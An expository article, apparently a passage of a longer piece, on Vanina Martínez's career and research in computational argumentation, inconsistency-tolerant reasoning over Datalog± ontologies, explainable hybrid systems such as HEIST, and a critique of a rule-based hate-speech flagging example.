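# Vanina Martínez on argumentation, explanation and trustworthy AI

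## Who Vanina Martínez is, and two ways of building AI

Vanina Martínez, who publishes as Maria Vanina Martinez, is an Argentine computer scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) in Barcelona, part of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC). Her field is knowledge representation and reasoning, the branch of AI in which people write knowledge in a formal language and a program draws conclusions from it. Much of her research is about what such a program should do when that knowledge contradicts itself, and how a person can see the reasons behind the program's answers. She also works on the ethics and governance of AI, and served on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Nearly all of her technical papers have co-authors.

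### Career

Martínez took her first degree in 2005 at the Universidad Nacional del Sur in Bahía Blanca, Argentina. Martinez's *Curriculum Vitae* (2014) lists an undergraduate thesis on how software agents could negotiate by exchanging arguments. She then moved to the University of Maryland, College Park, where she finished a doctorate under V.S. Subrahmanian in 2011. Several of her papers from those years deal with databases whose records conflict. One from 2007 is titled "How Dirty is Your Relational Database?", and in 2009 she and Anthony Hunter applied argumentation to the same problem. She also worked on software for forecasting the behaviour of terror groups, in projects funded by the US Air Force's research office.

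From October 2011 to mid-2014, Martínez was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford. Her 2016 *Curriculum Vitae* lists Georg Gottlob and Thomas Lukasiewicz as her supervisors. There she published her first papers on Datalog±, a family of rule languages for writing ontologies (formal descriptions of a domain) and answering questions over databases. Her later method for weighing arguments, defeasible Datalog±, extends it. In 2014 she returned to Bahía Blanca as a researcher at CONICET, Argentina's national research council. She later held a CONICET post at the University of Buenos Aires together with an assistant professorship.

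A biography in HCSS's *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report on military AI from a think tank in The Hague, dates her tenured post at IIIA-CSIC in Barcelona to 2023. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members*, dated 26 October 2023, still lists her there on a Ramón y Cajal fellowship, a Spanish research fellowship. Both can be right if she took the tenured post in the last weeks of the year. IIIA-CSIC's *Staff & Students* now lists her as a tenured scientist, and her own page, *Maria Vanina Martinez*, places her in the institute's logic and reasoning department.

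The UN body brought together 38 experts to propose ways of governing AI internationally, with a final report due in 2024, according to UNU-CPR, a policy research centre of the United Nations University. Before joining, Martínez had sat on the ethics committee of Argentina's science ministry and had spoken at events organised by UNESCO and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, among others. Her honours include a place on the 2018 list of ten AI researchers to watch in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and an Argentine Konex Award in 2023, according to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

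### A score and a chain of rules

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a customer called Ana. The bank could have used either of two quite different kinds of program to decide.

The first is a model learned from data. Engineers collect records of past loans, including whether each borrower repaid, and a training program adjusts the numbers in a formula, called weights, until its outputs fit the records. Given Ana's income, debts and payment history, the formula might return an estimated 31% chance of default, which is above the bank's limit of 25%. No one wrote the rules that produced this score. If the formula has only ten weights, a loan officer can still read it and see which of them counted against her. If it is a neural network with millions of weights, reading them would not help Ana or the officer. A model like this, whose inner workings do not show a person why it gave an output, is called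 an *opaque model*. Opaque models are usually learned from data, and they are often accurate.

The other kind of program works from a *knowledge base*, a store of facts and rules in a formal language. A *fact* is a statement about a particular thing. A *rule* is an if-then statement that applies to everything of some kind. Ana's case needs two of each:

- Fact: Ana earns 2,000 euros a month.
- Fact: Ana pays 900 euros a month on existing debts.
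- Rule 1: if a person's debt payments exceed 40% of income, that person is over-indebted.
- Rule 2: if an applicant is over-indebted, the bank refuses the loan.

Ana's debt payments come to 45% of her income, so rule 1 makes her over-indebted and rule 2 yields the refusal. Here the system outputs both the refusal and the steps that led to it, so Ana can check each step. If she paid off one of those debts last month, she knows which step to dispute.

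An *ontology* is a knowledge base that describes the things in a domain and the relations among them. A bank's ontology might contain the rules that every mortgage is a loan and that every loan has a borrower. A program can combine these rules with the single fact that Ana has a mortgage to conclude that some loan has a borrower, even if no database table has a column for borrowers.

Somebody has to write the rules, though, and for many tasks, such as recognising a face, nobody knows how. The chain of steps is also an incomplete explanation, since it shows that the bank applied a 40% threshold but not why the threshold is 40% rather than 50%.

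Martínez is interested in explicit rules, but she does not reject learned models. In the abstract of her IIIA-CSIC talk, *A Framework for XAI in Socio-Technical Systems*, she acknowledges that data-driven systems have shown their potential in many domains. But many of them cannot give users the rationale for their decisions, which she considers a major drawback in critical areas such as cybersecurity. The talk is about HEIST, a framework designed to combine rule-based and learned programs.

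### What a contradiction does to classical logic

A knowledge base contains a *contradiction* when its facts and rules cannot all be true together, so that some statement and its opposite both follow from them. This happens easily. Give the bank one more fact, that Ana's brother has guaranteed the loan and is solvent, and one more rule:

- Rule 3: if a solvent person guarantees a loan, the bank does not refuse it.

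Rules 1 and 2 still lead to a refusal, while rule 3 leads to the opposite. Each rule is sensible for most customers, so the conflict isn't the result of a careless mistake. *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases* (2013) lists general rules with exceptions, like these, among the most common causes of inconsistency, along with drawing on several sources that disagree.

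In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, the damage does not stay with Ana's loan. Let *p* stand for "the bank refuses Ana's loan" and let *q* be any statement at all, such as "Ana owns the bank". Then:

1. *p* holds, by rules 1 and 2.
2. So "*p* or *q*" holds, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is.
3. But *p* is false, by rule 3.
4. So *q* holds, because "*p* or *q*" is true and *p* is not the part that makes it true.

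Ana therefore owns the bank. The same four steps also prove that she does not own it, and that every other customer both deserves a loan and does not. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. If a program answers questions by classical deduction, one conflicting record among millions makes every answer worthless, because the program can derive "yes" for any question.

One response is to repair the knowledge base by removing facts or rules until the conflict disappears, but it is hard to decide what to remove. If the bank deletes rule 3, it loses something true about most guaranteed loans, and a program that only answers questions over other people's databases may not be allowed to delete anything. The alternative is to leave the contradiction in place and change what counts as following from the knowledge base, keeping sensible conclusions and excluding absurd ones. Martínez has worked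 on this second approach since her doctorate.

### Letting arguments compete

*Computational argumentation* is the branch of AI in which programs reach conclusions by weighing arguments for and against them. An *argument* here is a minimal, consistent set of facts and rules from which a claim follows. Minimal means that the set contains nothing unnecessary, so the argument against Ana's loan doesn't include her hair colour. Requiring consistency prevents the explosion. The proof that Ana owns the bank is not an argument, because it used both the refusal and its opposite, which makes the facts and rules behind it inconsistent.

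The remaining arguments are respectable but conflict with one another. Phan Minh Dung supplied the standard way of handling them in a 1995 paper, *On the Acceptability of Arguments*. He ignored what the arguments contain and looked only at which of them conflict. An *abstract argumentation framework* is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is a set of ordered pairs from A; if (*a*, *b*) is in R, then *a* attacks *b*. One can draw it as a diagram, with dots for arguments and arrows for attacks. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023), a survey of the field, calls the emergence of abstract argumentation "arguably the most consequential development" in the theory.

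Take three arguments about Ana's loan:

- *a*: the bank should refuse, because she is over-indebted.
- *b*: the bank should not refuse, because a solvent guarantor stands behind her.
- *c*: the guarantor is not solvent, because a court declared him bankrupt in March.

Suppose that the bank lets the rule about guarantors override the general rule about debt, and that it trusts the court record over its own note that the brother is solvent. Then *b* attacks *a*, *c* attacks *b*, and there are no other attacks. A procedure then labels each argument. An argument is "in" exactly when all its attackers are "out", "out" exactly when at least one attacker is "in", and "undecided" otherwise. Nothing attacks *c*, so *c* is in and *b* is out. Since *a*'s only attacker is out, *a* is in and the refusal stands. Without the court record, *b* would have been in and *a* out, so one new fact can reverse a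 conclusion. In classical logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion.

Some frameworks allow more than one result. If we drop *c* and the bank has no reason to prefer either rule, *a* and *b* attack each other. Three labellings then obey the conditions: *a* in and *b* out, *b* in and *a* out, or both undecided. Researchers call a policy for choosing among such results a *semantics*. The *grounded* semantics takes the most cautious labelling, which here leaves both arguments undecided. The *preferred* semantics accepts as much as it can without inconsistency, so it gives two rival results. The *stable* semantics requires that no argument remain undecided, which is impossible if, for example, three arguments attack one another in a circle. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) discusses this trade-off and adopts a compromise, the *semi-stable*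 semantics, which always gives a result and leaves as little undecided as possible. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026), which concerns a different kind of explanation, starts instead from all the labellings that obey the conditions. The right choice for a bank depends on whether a wrong refusal is worse than no decision, which the mathematics does not settle.

Dung's framework also does not specify where the arguments come from or why one attack succeeds while another fails. In the loan example, a person had to supply both. Defeasible logic programming, which Alejandro García and Guillermo Simari set out in 2004, addresses both questions. Its programs contain strict rules such as "A mortgage is a loan", which always hold, and *defeasible rules* such as "Over-indebted applicants do not get loans", which usually hold but give way to a better reason. The program builds arguments from these rules,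 finds the conflicts and compares the two sides of each. An argument is a *defeater* of another if it conflicts with it and is not weaker.

Martínez's work draws on both traditions, and her link to the second is personal. She assisted in Simari's logic course as a student in Bahía Blanca and again in 2015, and in 2012 she published a paper with him and García on presumptions in defeasible reasoning. (Gerardo Simari, a co-author on many of her other papers, is a different person.)

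Arguments may also make better explanations than a bare list of causes. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) gives the example of a university knowledge base with conflicting information about a man called Victor. He appears to teach a graduate course, which would make him a full professor and therefore a researcher. He also appears to be a teaching assistant on an undergraduate course, and teaching assistants cannot be researchers. When asked whether Victor is a researcher, existing methods answer "possibly" and return one set of facts that supports this answer and another that conflicts with it. The user still does not learn why the answer is "possibly" and not "no". A dialogue that goes through the objections to each claim and the replies to them can show why. The example illustrates this well, but it cannot establish that real users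 understand dialogues better.

### Explanation, accountability and trustworthiness

Discussions of "trustworthy AI" often treat these as one thing, and Ana's loan shows how they come apart.

An *explanation* tells Ana why the program gave this output, for example by showing the chain from her debts to the refusal. *Accountability* means that someone has to hear her complaint, correct any mistake and be liable if the refusal was unlawful. Only a person or an institution can be accountable, here presumably the bank, whatever properties the software has. The law can make a bank fully accountable for an opaque model's score. A bank can also give Ana a flawless chain of rules and then tell her that the software supplier is responsible, while the supplier sends her back to the bank.

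A system is *trustworthy* if people are justified in relying on it. Judging this takes evidence about how often the system is wrong, for which groups of customers, and whether someone can manipulate it. An opaque model that has predicted defaults correctly for years, on customers like Ana, may deserve more reliance than a knowledge base whose rules nobody has revised since interest rates doubled, even though the knowledge base can fully explain each of its bad decisions.

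The three support one another. Reasons give Ana something specific to contest, and they let the bank's auditors find the outdated rule that a score would have hidden. But an explanation can also raise people's trust in a system that does not deserve it, simply because the explanation sounds reasonable.

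## Settling contradictions by weighing arguments

Before Martínez applied argumentation to Datalog±, she studied methods based on repair. In 2012 she, Lukasiewicz and Gerardo Simari compared several ways of answering questions over a contradictory ontology in *Inconsistency Handling in Datalog+⁄− Ontologies*. The most widely accepted of these, *consistent answers*, came from database research. Two years later Martínez, Cristhian Deagustini, Marcelo Falappa and Guillermo Simari published an alternative, defeasible Datalog±, in *Inconsistency-Tolerant Reasoning in Datalog± Ontologies via an Argumentative Semantics*. They object that consistent answers follow the principle "when in doubt, throw it out", and would rather resolve a conflict by reasoning about it, using as much information as possible.

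### What cautious repair throws away

The paper's running example takes its characters from the Hannibal Lecter stories. It starts as an ordinary Datalog± ontology with four facts:

- Will collaborates with the FBI.
- The FBI is a security agency.
- Hannibal is Will's psychiatrist.
- Abigail is a victim.

Under the rules, anyone who collaborates with an agency works there, lives depend on any security agency, and anyone who works at an agency on which lives depend has a risky job. Under two more rules, anyone with a psychiatrist is in therapy and anyone in therapy is unstable. A constraint forbids anyone unstable from having a risky job. Will is unstable and has a risky job, so the ontology is inconsistent.

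A *repair* is a consistent subset of the facts to which one cannot add back any other fact without a contradiction. A *consistent answer* is a statement that follows from every repair. Martinez and colleagues do not list the repairs for this example, but their definition gives three. The contradiction needs all of the first three facts, so removing any one of them is enough:

| Fact removed | What the rules then yield |
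|---|---|
| Will collaborates with the FBI | Will is in therapy and unstable; lives depend on the FBI |
| The FBI is a security agency | Will works at the FBI, is in therapy and is unstable |
| Hannibal is Will's psychiatrist | Will works at the FBI and has a risky job; lives depend on the FBI |

Only "Abigail is a victim" holds in all three repairs. The system can no longer confirm that Will has a psychiatrist, although there is no record that he lacks one. Repairs of this kind delete only facts, even when the more likely source of the contradiction is a rule that makes a crude generalisation about people in therapy.

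### Five kinds of statement

Defeasible Datalog± lets the person who writes the ontology mark what is open to doubt. An ontology has five parts, (F, D, ΣT, ΣD, ΣNC):

- *Facts* (F) are statements about particular things that the system treats as certain.
- *Defeasible atoms* (D) are also statements about particular things, but other information can challenge them.
- *Strict rules* (ΣT) always hold.
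- *Defeasible rules* (ΣD) usually hold.
- *Constraints* (ΣNC) name pairs of statements that cannot both be true.

In the new version of the example, the three facts about Will and the FBI remain facts. "Abigail is a victim" becomes a defeasible atom, because some of her behaviour suggests she may be an accomplice. The rules that collaborators work at the agency and that psychiatric patients are in therapy stay strict. The other three rules become defeasible: that people in therapy are unstable, that lives depend on security agencies, and that work at such an agency is risky.

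The facts and strict rules must not conflict by themselves, so at least one side of every dispute has to rest on something defeasible. In 2018 the same four researchers took up a related problem in *How does incoherence affect inconsistency-tolerant semantics for Datalog±?* An ontology is incoherent when some of its rules clash with its constraints, so that applying those rules to any data causes a contradiction. This can easily happen when people merge ontologies from different sources.

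### From arguments to a verdict

In the paper's notation, an argument ⟨A, L⟩ pairs a claim L with the set A of statements and rules that supports it. A *sub-argument* of ⟨A, L⟩ is an argument whose supporting set is contained in A. One argument *attacks* another if its claim conflicts with the claim of any sub-argument of the other. An argument can therefore attack an intermediate step in another. For example, an argument whose claim conflicts with the claim that lives depend on the FBI would attack the argument that Will has a risky job.

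Whether an attack succeeds depends on a preference relation between arguments. An attacker is a *proper defeater* if it is stronger than the sub-argument it attacks, and a *blocking defeater* if neither is stronger.

A defeater may have defeaters of its own. An *argumentation line* is a sequence that starts with the argument under test and in which each argument defeats the one before it. Lines must be finite, and no argument may reappear later as a sub-argument, which prevents endless repetition. A blocking defeater, which only ties with the argument it attacks, may be followed only by a proper defeater.

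The *dialectical tree* for an argument contains all its permitted lines, with the argument at the root and each argument's defeaters as its children. The program labels the tree from the leaves upward as in Ana's case, using "undefeated" for "in" and "defeated" for "out". The system accepts a claim if at least one argument for it is labeled "undefeated" at the root of its tree.

Will's case has two competing arguments. One runs from his psychiatrist through therapy to instability, and the other from his work at the FBI to a risky job. Martinez and colleagues work out only the case where the instability argument is preferred. The other outcomes in this table follow from their definitions:

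| Stronger argument | "Will is unstable" | "Will has a risky job" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not accepted | not accepted |
| Instability | accepted | not accepted |
| Risky job | not accepted | accepted |

If neither argument is preferred, each is a blocking defeater of the other. In the tree for the instability argument, the root's only child is the risky-job argument. That child has no proper defeater, so the root is defeated. The risky-job argument is defeated in its own tree for the same reason. If the instability argument is stronger, the risky-job argument no longer defeats it, so the instability argument's tree has a single, undefeated node.

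In all three cases the system also accepts that Will is in therapy, that he works at the FBI, that lives depend on the FBI and that Abigail is a victim, because nothing attacks these claims. This is a large improvement on the single consistent answer, but much of it comes from the rewriting. Someone decided in advance that the records about Will were certain and the generalisations doubtful, which kept the conflict away from the records.

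### How the answers compare with those of other methods

For a fairer comparison, Martínez and colleagues translate an ordinary ontology into defeasible Datalog± mechanically, by turning every fact into a defeasible atom and keeping every rule strict. They then prove that, under any preference relation, the argument-based method accepts every consistent answer. Under any preference relation, it also accepts every answer from a variant of consistent answers that preserves conclusions drawn from deleted facts, and from several more cautious methods. It can accept other answers too. For example, a preference can let it accept that Will is unstable, which is not a consistent answer.

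The *brave* method, at the other extreme, accepts anything that follows from at least one repair. In the original example it accepts both that Will is unstable and that he has a risky job, although the constraint forbids the combination. Every claim that the argument-based method accepts is also a brave answer, but the argument-based method never accepts two claims that a constraint forbids together. Martinez and colleagues call this property non-conflicting entailment. They also compare the argument-based method with the *k-defeater* methods, which limit the size of the sets of facts that can count against a claim. These methods, too, can accept conflicting claims. With a suitable preference relation, the argument-based method gives only answers that the corresponding k-defeater method would also give, and its answers never conflict.

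So the method can draw more conclusions than consistent answers allow without contradicting itself. But this guarantee of consistency holds for *any* preference relation, even an arbitrary one that favours whichever claim comes first alphabetically. An auditor who finds no contradictions in the output has therefore learned nothing about whether the preferences are sensible. The paper leaves a full study of the method's computing requirements to future work, so it does not establish that the method would be fast enough for a large database.

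### Who decides which argument is stronger

The outcome in Will's case depends entirely on the preference relation, which Martinez and colleagues leave open. They mention *specificity*, a common criterion that favours the argument with more specific grounds, so "penguins do not fly" beats "birds fly". Specificity would not help here because the two arguments about Will start from unrelated facts.

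The parent method, defeasible logic programming, treats the criterion for comparing arguments as a replaceable module, so users can pick one that suits their application (García and Simari, 2014, *Defeasible logic programming*). In their examples, García and Simari rank the rules. One argument is then stronger than another if at least one of its rules outranks a rule in the other, and none of its rules is outranked by a rule in the other. In Will's case, the user making that choice would be whoever builds or runs the system, probably not Will, and they would have to write down whether the rule about therapy outranks the rules about risky work.

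Suppose the FBI suspends Will as unstable. The dialectical tree can show him that the argument from his therapy defeated the argument from his job, but not who ranked them that way or why. Unless the FBI records that information, Will can see exactly where he lost but has nobody to complain to. The division between strict and defeasible statements raises the same difficulty. García and Simari point out that no argument in their system can attack a claim that follows from facts and strict rules alone. If a clerk enters another patient's psychiatrist under Will's name and marks the record as a fact, Will has to get it changed outside the system.

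More than ten years after the 2014 paper, Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues (2025), in *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts*, still found that the question of how to specify preferences "remains largely unaddressed". They work with repairs instead of arguments, and they rank facts. Nobody can rank thousands of conflicting facts by hand, so they let people write *preference rules* from which a program derives the ranking. Their examples come from a university database:

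- Prefer the more recently added record.
- If records list someone as both associate and full professor, prefer "full professor", because universities promote people in that direction.
- If records list someone as both an administrator and an academic, and the database shows no teaching, prefer "administrator".

These rules can conflict. If the academic record is newer but the person teaches nothing, one rule ranks the academic record higher and another ranks the administrative one higher, which makes the ranking circular. Bienvenu and colleagues study how to tell whether a set of rules can ever produce such a circle, and they implement several ways of removing circles. Written preferences would help with accountability, since an auditor can read "prefer the newer record" and ask who approved it. Someone also needs to be responsible for the method of removing circles, because it can change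 which record wins.

### From arguments to explanations

Martinez and colleagues aim to handle inconsistency and do not offer their trees as explanations. García and Simari, by contrast, treat the whole set of dialectical trees that the program built to reach an answer, with every argument and its status, as the explanation of that answer. Such an explanation is faithful because the trees are the reasoning itself, not a story made up afterwards. However, the trees may be hard to read. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* describes an earlier approach with abstractly defined trees as impractical for non-experts, since it demands a deep understanding of formal arguments.

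Loan Ho, a co-author of that paper, had already worked on the problem for Datalog± ontologies whose facts are ordered by reliability. In *An Argumentative Approach for Handling Inconsistency in Prioritized Datalog± Ontologies*, Ho, Arch-int and colleagues (2022) translate such an ontology into one of Dung's frameworks of arguments and attacks. They prove that the repairs which best respect the order correspond to the sets of arguments that the framework accepts, so both methods give the same answers. From the framework they build a "dialogical explanation", a tree of arguments and counterarguments that shows why the system did or did not accept an answer. Their theorem ensures that the explanation matches the answer. They also expect these explanations to help users understand conflicts, though only an experiment could show whether they do.

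Hecham, Arioua and colleagues ran such an experiment in *An empirical evaluation of argumentation in explaining inconsistency tolerant query answering*, using a cautious repair method rather than Martínez's. They gave first-year computer science students seven fictitious, contradictory situations. In one, Jude is both a snake and a puma, which is impossible; snakes wear sunglasses and pumas wear running shoes. The system answers that Jude does not wear sunglasses. Some students saw a one-line explanation ("because Jude is a puma"), while others read a short dialogue in which Bob explains the answer to Alice. All the students then answered a new question about the same situation, such as whether Jude wears running shoes.

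In the first experiment, with 84 students, some who read the dialogues objected that Bob asserted things that weren't necessarily true. For the second, with 38 new students, the researchers had him say that Jude is "possibly" a puma. They conclude that dialogues work significantly better than one-line explanations, but only when the explainer's intent is clear. The new dialogue about Jude also stated the system's policy outright, saying that since both are possible, it is safer to assume no sunglasses. That sentence may have contributed more to the improvement than the back-and-forth did, in which case a one-line explanation that stated the policy might work as well.

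### Getting arguments from learned models

Where nobody can write the rules, one might try to get the arguments from a learned model.

Gould and Toni (2026), in *Deep Arguing*, train neural networks to build the structure of arguments themselves. Each argument is an example from the training data, such as a photograph labelled "ship". Examples support others with the same label and attack those with a different one. Neural networks set the initial strength of each argument and the weight of each support or attack. A new, unlabelled photograph attacks the examples that the networks judge irrelevant to it. The program then updates the strengths repeatedly:

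new strength of *i* = max(0, initial strength of *i* + sum over *j* of (weight from *j* to *i* × strength of *j*))

Attacks have negative weights and supports positive ones. Each possible label has a "target" argument, and the model predicts the label whose target ends up strongest. Every step is differentiable, so the networks can learn from mistakes in the final answer. To keep the graph small, Gould and Toni use only five typical examples per label.

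They measured performance by F1, which combines how many of a model's positive answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The figures are averages over five runs, with 100 as the maximum:

| Task | Deep Arguing | Ordinary network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Bank marketing | 76.8 | 77.4 | 72.3 |
| Chess endgames | 75.9 | 82.4 | 56.5 |
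| Forest cover | 67.1 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| Glioma (brain tumours) | 82.3 | 81.4 | 82.0 |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 76.7 | 77.9 | 70.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 84.0 | 82.7 | – |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.3 | 93.5 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 84.8 | 81.4 | – |

The argument structure reduces accuracy little or not at all, except on chess. The leads on digits and clothing are weak evidence of an advantage, because the ordinary network's scores on those datasets varied by about five points between runs. A decision tree, which a person can read directly, does almost as well as either network on the income and tumour data.

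The explanations are less transparent than those of a rule-based system. In a case study, the program labels a photograph as a ship rather than a truck. The graph shows that the program treated all but one of the example trucks as irrelevant, along with one ship photographed from above. The graph does not show what in the picture made the trucks irrelevant, because that judgement comes from features inside a neural network. It also covers only two labels and the stronger connections, since the full graph is too tangled to read. Gould and Toni also note that the method cannot use background knowledge, such as a rule that an expert already knows.

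Cakar and Kristensson (2025), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, analyse the text a model writes rather than the model itself. They argue that people are opaque too and we judge them by the arguments they give, so we should judge AI systems the same way. In their test case, a team of language-model agents writes a risk assessment. Another language model picks out the individual claims, and a smaller model labels each pair of claims as support, attack or neither. These labels form a graph, which a solver can search for large sets of claims that don't attack each other and that counter every attack on the set. A user can also add a list of known facts, and the program flags any claim that a fact attacks.

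On a standard collection of student essays, the best model for picking out claims scored 94.4 F1 on individual words, 5.7 points above the best comparable earlier result. When it had to find the exact beginning and end of each claim, it scored 87.0. Labelling the relations is harder. The best model reached 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the much smaller one that the system actually uses reached 0.79. On the test data, the smaller model missed about three in ten attacks, and every missed attack can leave a bad claim standing. There is even less evidence for the fact-checking. Cakar and Kristensson planted facts chosen to contradict particular statements in the risk assessment, and the system found the conflicts. This test did not measure how often the system would catch an error nobody had planted, or raise a false alarm.

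A graph of this kind can show whether a model's stated reasons are coherent, but not whether they produced its output. The person who writes the list of facts has much the same power as the person who ranks the arguments in defeasible Datalog±. Facts in the graph can attack claims but not the reverse, so a mistaken fact defeats every claim it attacks.

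## A design that joins rules to machine learning and explains its answers

Gould and Toni put arguments inside a neural network, whereas José Paredes, Juan Carlos Teze, Martínez and Gerardo Simari keep learned models and written rules separate. In their design, a learned model makes a narrow judgement, such as how offensive a post is, and rules written by people determine what follows from it. A system that combines learned models and rules in this way is called a *hybrid system*.

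The design grew out of an architecture for reasoning about malicious behaviour online, which Paredes, Simari and colleagues (2021) presented in *NetDER*. That work did not yet deal with explanations. *On the Importance of Domain-specific Explanations in AI-based Cybersecurity Systems* (Paredes, Teze and colleagues, 2021) addressed them with a list of requirements and a plan for the software. *The HEIC application framework for implementing XAI-based socio-technical systems* (Paredes, Teze and colleagues, 2022) called the plan HEIC (Hybrid Explainable and Interpretable Cybersecurity) and added an example about recommending news when some of the articles are fake.

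Teze, Paredes and colleagues (2023) then extended HEIC beyond cybersecurity in *Engineering User-centered Explanations to Query Answers in Ontology-driven Socio-technical Systems*. They renamed it HEIST, for Hybrid Explainable and Interpretable Socio-Technical systems. A *socio-technical system* consists of people and software acting together, as on a social media platform. HEIST is an application framework, a set of general templates from which programmers build particular systems.

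### Five properties of a good explanation

The 2021 report starts from the situation of people who defend computer systems. Their data change constantly, attackers plant false evidence, and the users range from ordinary consumers to specialist analysts. From this Paredes and colleagues derive five properties that explanations should have:

- *Awareness of time.* Attackers change their methods when defenders respond, so an explanation that was right an hour ago may be wrong now. It should refer to particular moments or periods.
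- *Awareness of abnormality.* Analysts look for unusual events, so an explanation should identify what was unusual. An unusual event can also trigger an explanation.
- *Awareness of inconsistency.* Contradictions in the data or in the answers can spoil an explanation, so the system should be able to identify them.
- *Awareness of uncertainty.* Much of the evidence is doubtful or incomplete, and explanations should take account of that.
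- *Fitness for human users.* People have to be able to understand the explanation and interact with it.

Paredes and colleagues found only one of the five properties, awareness of uncertainty, in the existing methods they reviewed. They chose the properties by analysing the field, not by asking analysts what they needed, and they do not propose a way to measure whether a system has them.

### What passes between the modules

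HEIST has six modules:

- *Data Ingestion* collects data from different sources, cleans them and builds the knowledge base.
- *Sub-symbolic Services* are the learned models. Each takes some data, such as the text of a post, and returns a value, such as 0.6 for offensive language.
- *Symbolic Reasoning* holds the rules. It receives the cleaned data and the models' outputs, and draws conclusions from both.
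- *Query Answering* takes a user's question and coordinates the other modules to answer it.
- *Explanations* uses the facts and rules behind an answer, and can also call on the learned models.
- *Human in the Loop* handles what people send to the system: questions, requests for explanations, ratings of those explanations, and rankings of data sources by usefulness.

A model's score enters the knowledge base like any other fact, so programmers can replace one model with another without rewriting the rules. But if the new model tends to give higher scores, the system will flag more posts even though the rules haven't changed.

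In their 2021 plan, Paredes and colleagues suggest using computational argumentation in the reasoning module, the explanations module, or both. The example that Teze and colleagues later worked out instead uses ontological rules in Datalog±, without the defeasible rules and preferences of Martínez's 2014 method.

### From suspicious posts to suspicious people

The example is NETDER-HS, a design for detecting hate speech on a social platform. Three learned classifiers score each post from 0 to 1: one for offensive language, one for hate speech, and one for hate speech in light of the context. Nine rules then create *hypotheses*, which are unconfirmed suspicions. A hypothesis about a post is red, orange or yellow, depending on the danger level.

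| Rule | Condition | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | Offensive-language score above 0.5, and the post targets a person or group | Post is hate speech (red) |
| r2 | Offensive-language score above 0.2 | Post is hate speech (orange) |
| r3 | Hate-speech score above 0.5 | Post is hate speech (red) |
| r4 | Hate-speech score between 0.2 and 0.5, and context score above 0.5 | Post is hate speech (orange) |
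| r5 | The user who posted it is a suspected hater | Post is hate speech (yellow) |
| r6 | User is suspected of responsibility for two different posts | User is a hater |
| r7 | Post has a flag of any colour, the user shared it early, and its "viral" value is at least 0.7 | User is responsible for the post |
| r8 | User is suspected of responsibility for a post and is repeatedly banned | User is a hater |
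| r9 | User is suspected of responsibility for a post and has more bans than the average user | User is repeatedly banned |

Suppose a post insults a particular person and scores 0.6 for offensive language. Since 0.6 is above 0.5 and the post has a target, r1 gives it a red flag. The post also meets r2's weaker condition, so the system derives an orange flag. A second post scores 0.35 for hate speech, which is too low for r3. But it lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and the context classifier gives the post 0.7, so r4 flags it orange.

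The "viral" value in r7 comes from a simulation of how the post will spread. In the example, users who are not popular repost what their popular neighbours have reposted, and the program averages the forecasts for all users.

Suppose a user called Diego was among the first to share both posts, and both have viral values above 0.7. Under r7 he is suspected of being responsible for each post, and under r6 that makes him a suspected hater. Then r5 puts a yellow flag on everything he has posted, including harmless posts such as a recipe.

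The rules form a loop, but Teze and colleagues describe each one separately and do not discuss what happens when the system applies them repeatedly. Because r7 accepts any flag, the posts about the cat and the lentils can now count as evidence. If both are spreading fast and another user, Lucía, shared them early, r7 makes her a suspect for both posts, r6 makes her a suspected hater, and r5 flags everything she has posted, even though no classifier has found a problem with anything she wrote or shared. The threshold for viral posts slows this process down, but none of the nine rules counts in a user's favour.

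Teze and colleagues define a responsible user as someone who may have spread hate speech unwittingly, and a hater as someone who posts it knowingly. But under r6, two acts that may both have been unwitting are enough for a user to be suspected of being a hater. Someone who shares hateful posts to criticise them could easily come under this suspicion.

### Whether visible rules help the accused

Because Lucía can see the rules, she can contest them as well as her own flag. She can propose that r7 ignore yellow flags, which would stop suspicion from reaching her through the cat and the lentils. A model trained to score users directly might have learned the same guilt by association from the data, and nobody could point to a rule to change.

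Other faults are just as easy to find. On a platform where most people have never been banned, the average number of bans is close to zero, so a single ban makes someone "repeatedly banned" under r9. The accepted manuscript also mistakenly uses the same variable in r9 for the user's bans and for the average, so the printed rule does not make the comparison that the text describes.

However, Lucía needs to see the facts as well as the rules. The full derivation of a yellow flag on one of her holiday photographs applies rules eleven times and relies on Diego's posts and the two posts he shared. A list of the rules involved would not mention Diego. The full derivation would help her much more, but it would also reveal that the platform suspects him. And if the platform publishes its rules to everyone, people who do want to spread hate speech can learn from r7 to wait a little before they share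 a post.

Martínez's earlier method offers another way to break the loop. The platform could make r5 defeasible and add a second defeasible rule, under which a post with very low scores from all three classifiers is not hate speech. If the argument from the low scores is stronger, the cat photograph is not flagged and Lucía does not come under suspicion. Someone would still have to decide that the scores outweigh Diego's reputation.

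### A menu of explanations

A user who wants to know the reasons for an answer first chooses where the explanation should get its information. Teze and colleagues offer five sources: the rules, the facts, the rules and facts together, the course of the simulated spread, and the final result of that simulation. The user then picks one or two of seven styles:

| Style | What the user gets | Example |
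|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | A comparison with a similar case | The answers for John and for Paul, a similar user |
| Counterfactual | A change that could alter the answer | The post would have a yellow flag if its author were a suspected hater |
| Justification-based | A minimal set of facts and rules from which the answer follows | Rule r1 and the facts that it needs |
| Data-driven | A simpler approximation of a learned model | The words that contributed most to the score |
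| Statistical | Numbers that summarise relevant data | How many posts and bans a user has |
| Simulation-based | A forecast of how something will spread | The share of users likely to repost within three days |
| Contextual | Related information that the system did not use | Where the people who reposted it live |

Take the insulting post with the score of 0.6, and suppose that only r1 and r2 apply to it. In plain words, two explanations of its red flag could read:

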